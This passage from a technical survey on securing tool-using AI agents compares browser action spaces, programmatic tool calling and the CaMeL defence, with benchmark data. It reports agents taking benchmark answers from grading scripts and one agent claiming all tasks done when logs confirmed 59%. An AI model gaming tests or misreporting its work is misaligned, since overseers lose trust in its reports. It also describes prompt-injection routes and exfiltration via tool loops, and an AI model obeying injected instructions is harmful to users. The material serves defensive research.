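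| Action space | What the agent can reach | What software can check before an action | What the agent may be unable to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that a site offers | the operations behind those functions | the function's name and each typed argument | anything without a function |
| Listed page elements | controls on the current page | the page's address and the element's type and label | use content that the page doesn't list as elements |
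| Mouse and keyboard | every program on the screen | positions, keys and a picture of the screen | little that a person could do there |

Some safety checks are easy when an agent clicks elements chosen from a list. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), Microsoft's Playwright server for MCP gives the model the roles and labels of the elements on a page, and the tools can use the same information to enforce safety rules. For example, a tool could refuse to click a button labelled "Delete account". But the site's owner chooses the labels, so a dishonest owner could label a purchase button "Continue".

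Some content doesn't appear in the list of elements. Anthropic mentions embedded video, remote desktops and interfaces that a page draws as a picture. Its browser tool handles these with screenshots and clicks at coordinates, which still keeps the agent inside the web page. Forbidding coordinates makes every action easier to check, but the agent can no longer use a map or drawing program that is drawn as a picture.

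Anthropic leaves two especially powerful browser tools off by default. One runs JavaScript that the model writes, with the page's full privileges, so it is an interpreter with access to the user's signed-in session. The other uploads files, and a malicious page could use it to obtain any file the software can read. Anthropic advises restricting uploads to a dedicated folder. If that folder also received the browser's downloads, the agent could upload any file a page had caused the browser to download.

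For work outside the browser, Anthropic offers a computer use tool that operates a whole desktop through screenshots and coordinates. An agent with this tool can run shell commands if a command window is open, and it can use any other browser on the computer, where the developer's address rules may not apply. A developer who needs desktop control should run the desktop in an isolated environment and restrict its network access from outside that environment.

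### Functions that websites provide

A site can instead offer typed functions, such as a search for trains between two stations on a given date. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft specification that lets a site offer agents JavaScript functions as tools. A different proposal with the same name, *webMCP* (2025), would have sites publish a file that describes each control on a page, with its parameters and a security policy.

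The group's version is still experimental. Google confirmed a public trial in version 149 of Chrome in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers hands at last* (2026). Minutes from W3C (2026), the web's main standards body, show that its architecture group had not delivered its review by August 20. An agent can also use the functions only in a browser with an open tab or similar window, according to The Drop Times' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support*.

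Typed functions limit what the agent can ask a site to do, but the site controls what each function does. The site also supplies the function descriptions, which enter the model's context and can contain a prompt injection. Any free-form argument still sends text to the site. The developer therefore needs a list of trusted sites and should check the arguments before each call.

### Functions against clicks

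In *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing*, Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) wrote functions for more than ten websites and tested them on over 100 complex tasks. They report that every task succeeded. For comparison, they cite IBM's CUGA, a leading browser agent that completed 61.7% of tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, and 35.4% of its tasks that involved several sites.

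These results come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure the benefit of functions. The researchers also wrote functions for the sites their tasks used, but an agent on the open web will often find none.

In one of their examples, a user wanted hotels in Anchorage ranked by their total distance to a set of museums. An agent with a function that returns the distance between two places could calculate each hotel's total. An agent that worked by clicking never calculated the distance from each hotel to each museum, so it couldn't produce the ranking.

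The distance function runs a fixed series of clicks on Google Maps. If it can't find the result on the page, it returns "N/A", so someone has to repair it when Google changes the layout. Jiang and colleagues argue that maintaining one shared function is better than having every agent work out the clicks each time. They also let an agent go back to clicking when no function works. This allows it to complete some tasks it would otherwise fail, but it also restores the freedom that the functions removed.

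Several comparisons on WebArena can show how much site functions help an agent, but not how many tasks it would lose if it had only those functions. *The Tool Illusion* (2026), for example, compares agents with and without site functions, including more than 400 that a system called SkillWeaver generated automatically. In the systems it covers, functions supplement ordinary browsing. Chrome's trial won't measure the loss either if it records only how much agents use the tools and how long calls take, the metrics named in its announcement, *Intent to Experiment*. A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks with functions only, with clicks only, and with both. *MCPWorld* (2025) offers a testbed for all three kinds of agent.

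Such a test should not rely on the agents' own reports. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) checked 152 tasks against a log of what happened in the interface. One agent reported finishing every task, but the log confirmed only 59%. The benchmark includes agents that use page elements and others that see only screenshots. These probably differ in their models as well as their actions, so their scores alone can't show what an agent loses when it may click only listed elements.

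A developer can also separate reading from acting. A quarantined agent could browse widely and pass on only numbers and choices from a fixed list, a restriction that did not measurably reduce the shopping agent's utility. The agent that places the order would then need access to only one shop. Each page request from the quarantined agent would still send a message out, which is another reason to keep private data out of its context.

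## Can an agent combine tools freely and still be held to an approved catalogue?

To rank ten hotels in Anchorage by total distance to six museums, an agent needs 60 distances. If it calls a distance function once for each pair, it has to write 60 calls, read 60 results and add them up itself. With a shell, it could write a short script instead, but it could also do anything else the shell's permissions allow.

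Programmatic tool calling lets an agent write a script without giving it a shell. The developer supplies a typed catalogue, a fixed set of approved tools with typed arguments. The model writes a program whose only outside actions are calls to those tools.

### General computation, limited effects

For the hotels, the model might write:

```python
totals = {}
for hotel in hotels:
    totals[hotel] = sum(get_distance(hotel, m) for m in museums)
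print(sorted(totals, key=totals.get)[:3])
```

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* explains that such a program pauses at each tool call while the developer's software carries out the call. The result then goes back to the program. Only the program's final output, in this case the names of three hotels, enters the model's context.

The program can contain any loops, branches and arithmetic, so it can compute anything that time and memory allow. Its only effect on the outside world is requesting distances. The agent chooses the program, but the interpreter that runs it can't open files, contact servers or start other programs.

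Loops make some existing problems worse. A single loop can write a program to a file one permitted character at a time, or spell out a secret through public labels in seconds. Anthropic counts each call from a program separately towards its rate limits, but the developer's server should also cap the total number of calls.

The savings depend on the task. In Anthropic's internal tests, programmatic calling reduced billed input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. Programmatic calling cost about 8% more on a customer service benchmark where each turn needs only one or two sequential calls, and the scores did not change.

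### Closing the other exits

The catalogue limits an agent's effects only if the agent's program has no other way to act. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a runtime that comes close to this. Each program runs in a fresh, isolated JavaScript engine with no direct network access and no general-purpose file system, and it cannot start another program. The runtime keeps nothing from one program to the next.

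Other systems use the same name for less restricted designs. Anthropic says its version runs programs in a container that also supports shell commands and file operations. The agent can run any program inside that container, so the developer depends on the container's isolation as well as the catalogue. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran the model's programs in an ordinary shell process. This was harmless in their experiment because the tools were dummies, but a developer who copied the design would give the agent shell access.

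The catalogue must also contain no tool that passes its input to a general interpreter. OpenAI lets developers include a shell or code interpreter among the tools that programs can call, which restores the capabilities the runtime left out. Anthropic's documentation opens with an example tool that takes a complete SQL query as a string, so that tool's safety depends on the database account's permissions.

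Each call still needs the usual checks. Anthropic doesn't support strict schemas with programmatic calling, so the server has to validate every argument itself. OpenAI advises developers to check permissions for each call even when it comes from a hosted program, and to use direct calls by default for actions that change data or need approval. Anthropic also warns that tool results may contain code, which is dangerous if the program executes it.

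Even when both conditions are met, an attacker can still use prompt injection to misuse the approved tools. If a program prints part of a web page, the model reads that text before writing the next program, and an instruction in the text could change what the next program does.

### CaMeL's plan, interpreter and labels

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) addresses this by having the model write the program before any outside data is fetched. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the approach with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe.

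A privileged model receives the request and the descriptions of the tools, but nothing from the calendar. From these it writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

```python
events = read_calendar(day="today")
summary = quarantined_model("List these events by time", events)
send_email(to="john.doe@company.com", body=summary)
```

CaMeL's own interpreter then runs the plan. It fetches the events and passes them to a quarantined model. As in Willison's design, the privileged model handles the events and the summary only as opaque variables.

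The interpreter also labels each value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on CaMeL, describes two labels, one for where the value came from and one for who may read it. A new value depends on the values used to make it, and the interpreter keeps track of that. In this example, the labels might be:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| John's address | the user's request | anyone |
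| `events` | the calendar | the user, plus the guests at each event |
| `summary` | the calendar, through the quarantined model | only people who may read every event |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function written by the developer. A policy for `send_email` could require that the recipient be allowed to read everything in the message. If today's calendar included a medical appointment that John isn't allowed to see, the interpreter would stop an email sending him the calendar.

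A stranger might send an invitation containing an instruction to forward the user's inbox. The quarantined model may follow that instruction and write nonsense in the summary, but the plan has no step that opens the inbox, so the assistant cannot forward it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the stranger can still change what the email to John says.

CaMeL can label each value separately because the model that writes the plan never reads the values, whereas ChainCaps needs one budget for the model's whole context.

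### When the plan becomes an interpreter

A plan may branch on untrusted data, for example by sending one reply if an email contains an invoice and another if it doesn't. The email's sender can then influence which branch runs, but can't add a new one. This restriction gives little protection if the branches cover every tool.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports such a case from a rerun of CaMeL without its policies. The user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The model couldn't see the file, so it wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. That made its plan an interpreter for the file, and two attacks succeeded. A developer can prevent this with policies that stop untrusted text from choosing consequential actions, but the user's request then fails.

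The policies also matter for more ordinary plans. In the same reruns with the model MiMo-v2.5, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the policies off. Turning them on let CaMeL block every attack, but its utility fell sharply.

A second agent can also be a sink. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one CaMeL agent delegates to others by calling them as tools. The first agent's plan can include a summary of outside data in its message. The receiving agent treats the whole message as its user's request and bases its own plan on it, including any instruction injected through the summary. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving the call two arguments, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planner can't see. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

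The language the plan is written in also needs limits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even restricted Python keeps features that make programs hard to analyse in advance, such as the ability to inspect and alter their own structure. It recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that can't run forever.

None of this protects the user from the model's own mistakes, such as a plan that deletes the calendar. A policy might block that plan, but the plan could not run at all if the catalogue had no tool for deleting calendars.

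### How many tasks CaMeL loses

CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated assistants, varies greatly with the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) quotes CaMeL's own results for two of them:

| Environment | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 62.5% |
| Office | 53.8% | 81.4% |
| Messaging | 48.6% | 68.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 74.3% |

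Weighted by the number of attack trials in each environment, these figures average about 45% and 76%. One attack out of 963 succeeded against the second model and none against the first. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro without CaMeL completed 78.4% of AgentDojo tasks when there were no attacks. The two runs had different conditions, so the difference of about 33 points is only a rough estimate of how much CaMeL lowers that model's completion rate.

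Other groups that ran CaMeL have reported low utility. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks when not under attack, while Progent and the paper's own system each completed 59. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. Hempel and colleagues also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the legitimate tasks. These researchers were all comparing CaMeL with their own systems, and may have spent less effort on making it work well.

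CaMeL's utility can depend heavily on how it is set up. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's result and work out its format, but CaMeL's planner has to write code for a result it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output to get reasonable utility. They then tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark. CaMeL lowered utility by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These runs had no policies, so they measure only the loss from planning in advance.

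The security gain was also smaller for the strongest models. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL and 0.5% with it. None of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded with or without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attacks adapted to the model might succeed.

CaMeL also takes longer to run. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes the delay to writing the program, rewriting it after errors, and calling the quarantined model. The token overhead can still be moderate, because the planner doesn't reread the whole history at every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a computer-use agent's token overhead was 1.88 times with CaMeL-style planning and 29.6 times with a version of FIDES, which calls its planner again after each step.

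### Five interfaces for office work

CaMeL combines a catalogue with a defence against injection, so its results don't show how much the catalogue alone hinders the agent. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same tasks through five interfaces. The first had only typed tools, called directly, the second had only a shell, and the third had both. The fourth had a shell and a folder where the agent could save scripts for later tasks. The fifth used programmatic tool calling, with a restricted Python runtime as the only way to act.

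The first benchmark, TheAgentCompany, simulates a software company with four online services and 17 artificial coworkers. Its 174 tasks include programming, screening job applicants and keeping two project trackers consistent. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and the token counts and costs are averages per task.

| Interface | Opus 4.8 score | Opus 4.8 tokens, cost | GPT-5.5 score | GPT-5.5 tokens, cost |
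|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% (38.7–51.0) | 945,000, $1.20 | 45.3% (39.3–51.3) | 465,000, $0.66 |
| Typed tools and shell | 67.2% (61.3–73.0) | 569,000, $0.55 | 66.3% (60.3–72.2) | 508,000, $0.60 |
| Shell | 69.4% (63.7–74.9) | 264,000, $0.37 | 67.1% (61.4–72.7) | 377,000, $0.56 |
| Shell and saved scripts | 67.1% (61.2–72.7) | 249,000, $0.35 | 66.4% (61.0–71.8) | 436,000, $0.61 |
| Programmatic calling | 52.9% (46.8–59.1) | 406,000, $0.64 | 45.1% (39.2–51.2) | 242,000, $0.54 |

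The second benchmark, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Agents answer questions from shared files or create and edit documents.

| Interface | Opus 4.8 score | Opus 4.8 tokens, cost | GPT-5.5 score | GPT-5.5 tokens, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 41.1% (37.4–44.8) | 397,000, $0.73 | 39.8% (36.1–43.4) | 328,000, $0.52 |
| Typed tools and shell | 47.2% (43.5–50.8) | 396,000, $0.60 | 45.5% (41.8–49.3) | 257,000, $0.42 |
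| Shell | 48.5% (44.9–52.2) | 215,000, $0.48 | 44.6% (40.8–48.3) | 176,000, $0.40 |
| Shell and saved scripts | 46.9% (43.3–50.7) | 237,000, $0.50 | 45.9% (42.2–49.7) | 228,000, $0.44 |
| Programmatic calling | 40.1% (36.5–43.7) | 337,000, $0.61 | 37.8% (34.2–41.5) | 256,000, $0.48 |

The scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks, so full completion rates are lower. On TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 fully completed 24.1% of tasks with typed tools, 29.9% with programmatic calling and 50.6% with a shell.

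Programmatic calling used 15% to 57% fewer tokens than direct calls to the same tools, but didn't consistently raise the score. In Mak and colleagues' task-by-task comparison, programmatic calling scored 3.5 points higher than direct calls on TheAgentCompany and 1.5 points lower on APEX-Agents, though the APEX-Agents difference could be due to chance. The shell outscored programmatic calling by 21.2 points on TheAgentCompany (17.0 to 25.5) and by 7.7 on APEX-Agents (5.2 to 10.2). These results are much stronger evidence for a shell than Vercel's five-query test of its data agent.

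### What the gap measures

The shell may do better partly because models are less used to writing programs that call tools from a catalogue. On TheAgentCompany, only 65.2% of programmatic calls succeeded, compared with 93.3% of direct calls and 92.1% of calls by the agent that had only a shell. Mak and colleagues suggest that programs have trouble coordinating several tools and recovering when one fails partway through. Programmatic calling also had the largest share of failures in which the agent's final message was cut off, a problem that better software might fix.

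Still, unfamiliar syntax probably explains less than half of the gap. The agents that called typed tools directly used a familiar format and their calls rarely failed, yet they scored about as badly as the programmatic agents. Both groups used the same catalogue.

Patel and colleagues gave 14 models 309 function-calling problems, and 11 did at least as well with programs as with direct calls. Opus 4.8 scored 84.8% both ways. Three older OpenAI models scored about 20 to 27 points lower with programs because they wrote the code for a line break instead of an actual line break, which made longer programs fail. The dummy tools only returned their arguments, so this test shows that newer models can write the calls, but not that they can handle real results. Yang and colleagues' coding agents handled real results and did almost as well when they could act only by running code, but nothing limited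 what that code could do.

If the catalogue accounts for most of the gap, some of the loss may come from missing tools a developer could safely add. TheAgentCompany has no catalogue, so Mak and colleagues built one with 60 tools. It covers the services the tasks need, but not every operation a shell could perform. A different team might have built a better or worse one, and the confidence intervals don't reflect that uncertainty.

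The scripts that agents saved for later tasks suggest what the catalogue lacked. On APEX-Agents, which supplied 20 tools, one script extracted text from files and another searched office documents. Neither had a direct counterpart in the catalogue, and together they account for 42% of the recorded uses of the 15 most popular scripts. A developer could offer both as typed tools that only read files in one folder. On TheAgentCompany, about 93% of the corresponding uses were of scripts for services the catalogue already covered, though it may have lacked the particular operations the agents needed.

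The rest of the loss comes from the restriction itself. The gap between typed tools and a shell was widest in software engineering, where an agent may need to run the code it has written. Lin and colleagues' bug-fixing agents did only slightly worse when they couldn't run tests, but they still had a shell.

Another test condition could help separate these causes by keeping the programmatic format but adding a shell to the catalogue as one more function. The gain over ordinary programmatic calling would show how much of the loss comes from tools missing from the catalogue, and any remaining gap to the plain shell would show how much comes from the format. Adding only the two document tools to the original catalogue would then show how much of the loss a developer can recover without a shell.

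### Security in the Microsoft study

Mak and colleagues didn't measure security, so their scores reflect what the agents lost through the restriction but not what it might have stopped them from doing. During development, the researchers saw agents with a shell take answers from the benchmark's grading scripts in a public repository and read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of contacting them. No attacker was involved. They blocked access to the repository and encrypted the files before the reported runs, but any similar shortcut they missed would inflate the scores of agents with a shell.

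The 60-tool catalogue isn't necessarily safe either. One of its tools commits files to GitLab, a service for storing and testing code. GitLab can run commands from a project's settings file when someone commits a change, so this tool is a sink if the company has turned that feature on. The tool then needs the same safeguards as an edit-only agent whose changes go to a build server. A restricted runtime wouldn't help, because the commands would run on another machine.

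Isolating a shell has a similar limitation. In TheAgentCompany, the agent needs access to the company's chat, files and project tracker. A container can protect the computer it runs on, but a shell inside it can still send those services any request the agent's account allows.

### Typed tools alongside a shell

Typed tools can also be easier to use than a shell. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate an Android phone through text commands. They compared a shell alone with a shell plus four typed tools for querying databases and reading, writing and finding files, using the 116 tasks of the AndroidWorld benchmark.

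| Agent software | Model | Utility, shell → shell and typed tools | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | GPT-5.3 Codex | 49.7% → 61.5% | −23.1% |
| Terminus-2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% → 63.2% | −28.1% |
| mini-swe-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.5% → 70.7% | −13.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.5% → 66.1% | −0.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.8% → 71.8% | +3.3% |

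Gu and colleagues found that the three other combinations they tested changed by at most 1.1 points. They attribute part of GPT-5.3 Codex's improvement to the typed tools automatically adding the quotation marks that stop a shell from treating text as instructions. The model frequently got these marks wrong. In one pair of runs, adding them automatically turned a failure into a success, and in another it avoided several repeated attempts.

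These results fit with those of Mak and colleagues, whose stronger models gained nothing measurable from having typed tools alongside a shell, and with Fan and colleagues' finding that typed tools mainly help models that are weak at using a shell. But the phone agents always kept their shell, so their gains don't show how well they would do with the typed tools alone. Those tools might not make a safe catalogue either. Gu and colleagues expanded the set to twelve tools for a harder benchmark, and one of the twelve runs shell commands on the server behind the phone's apps.
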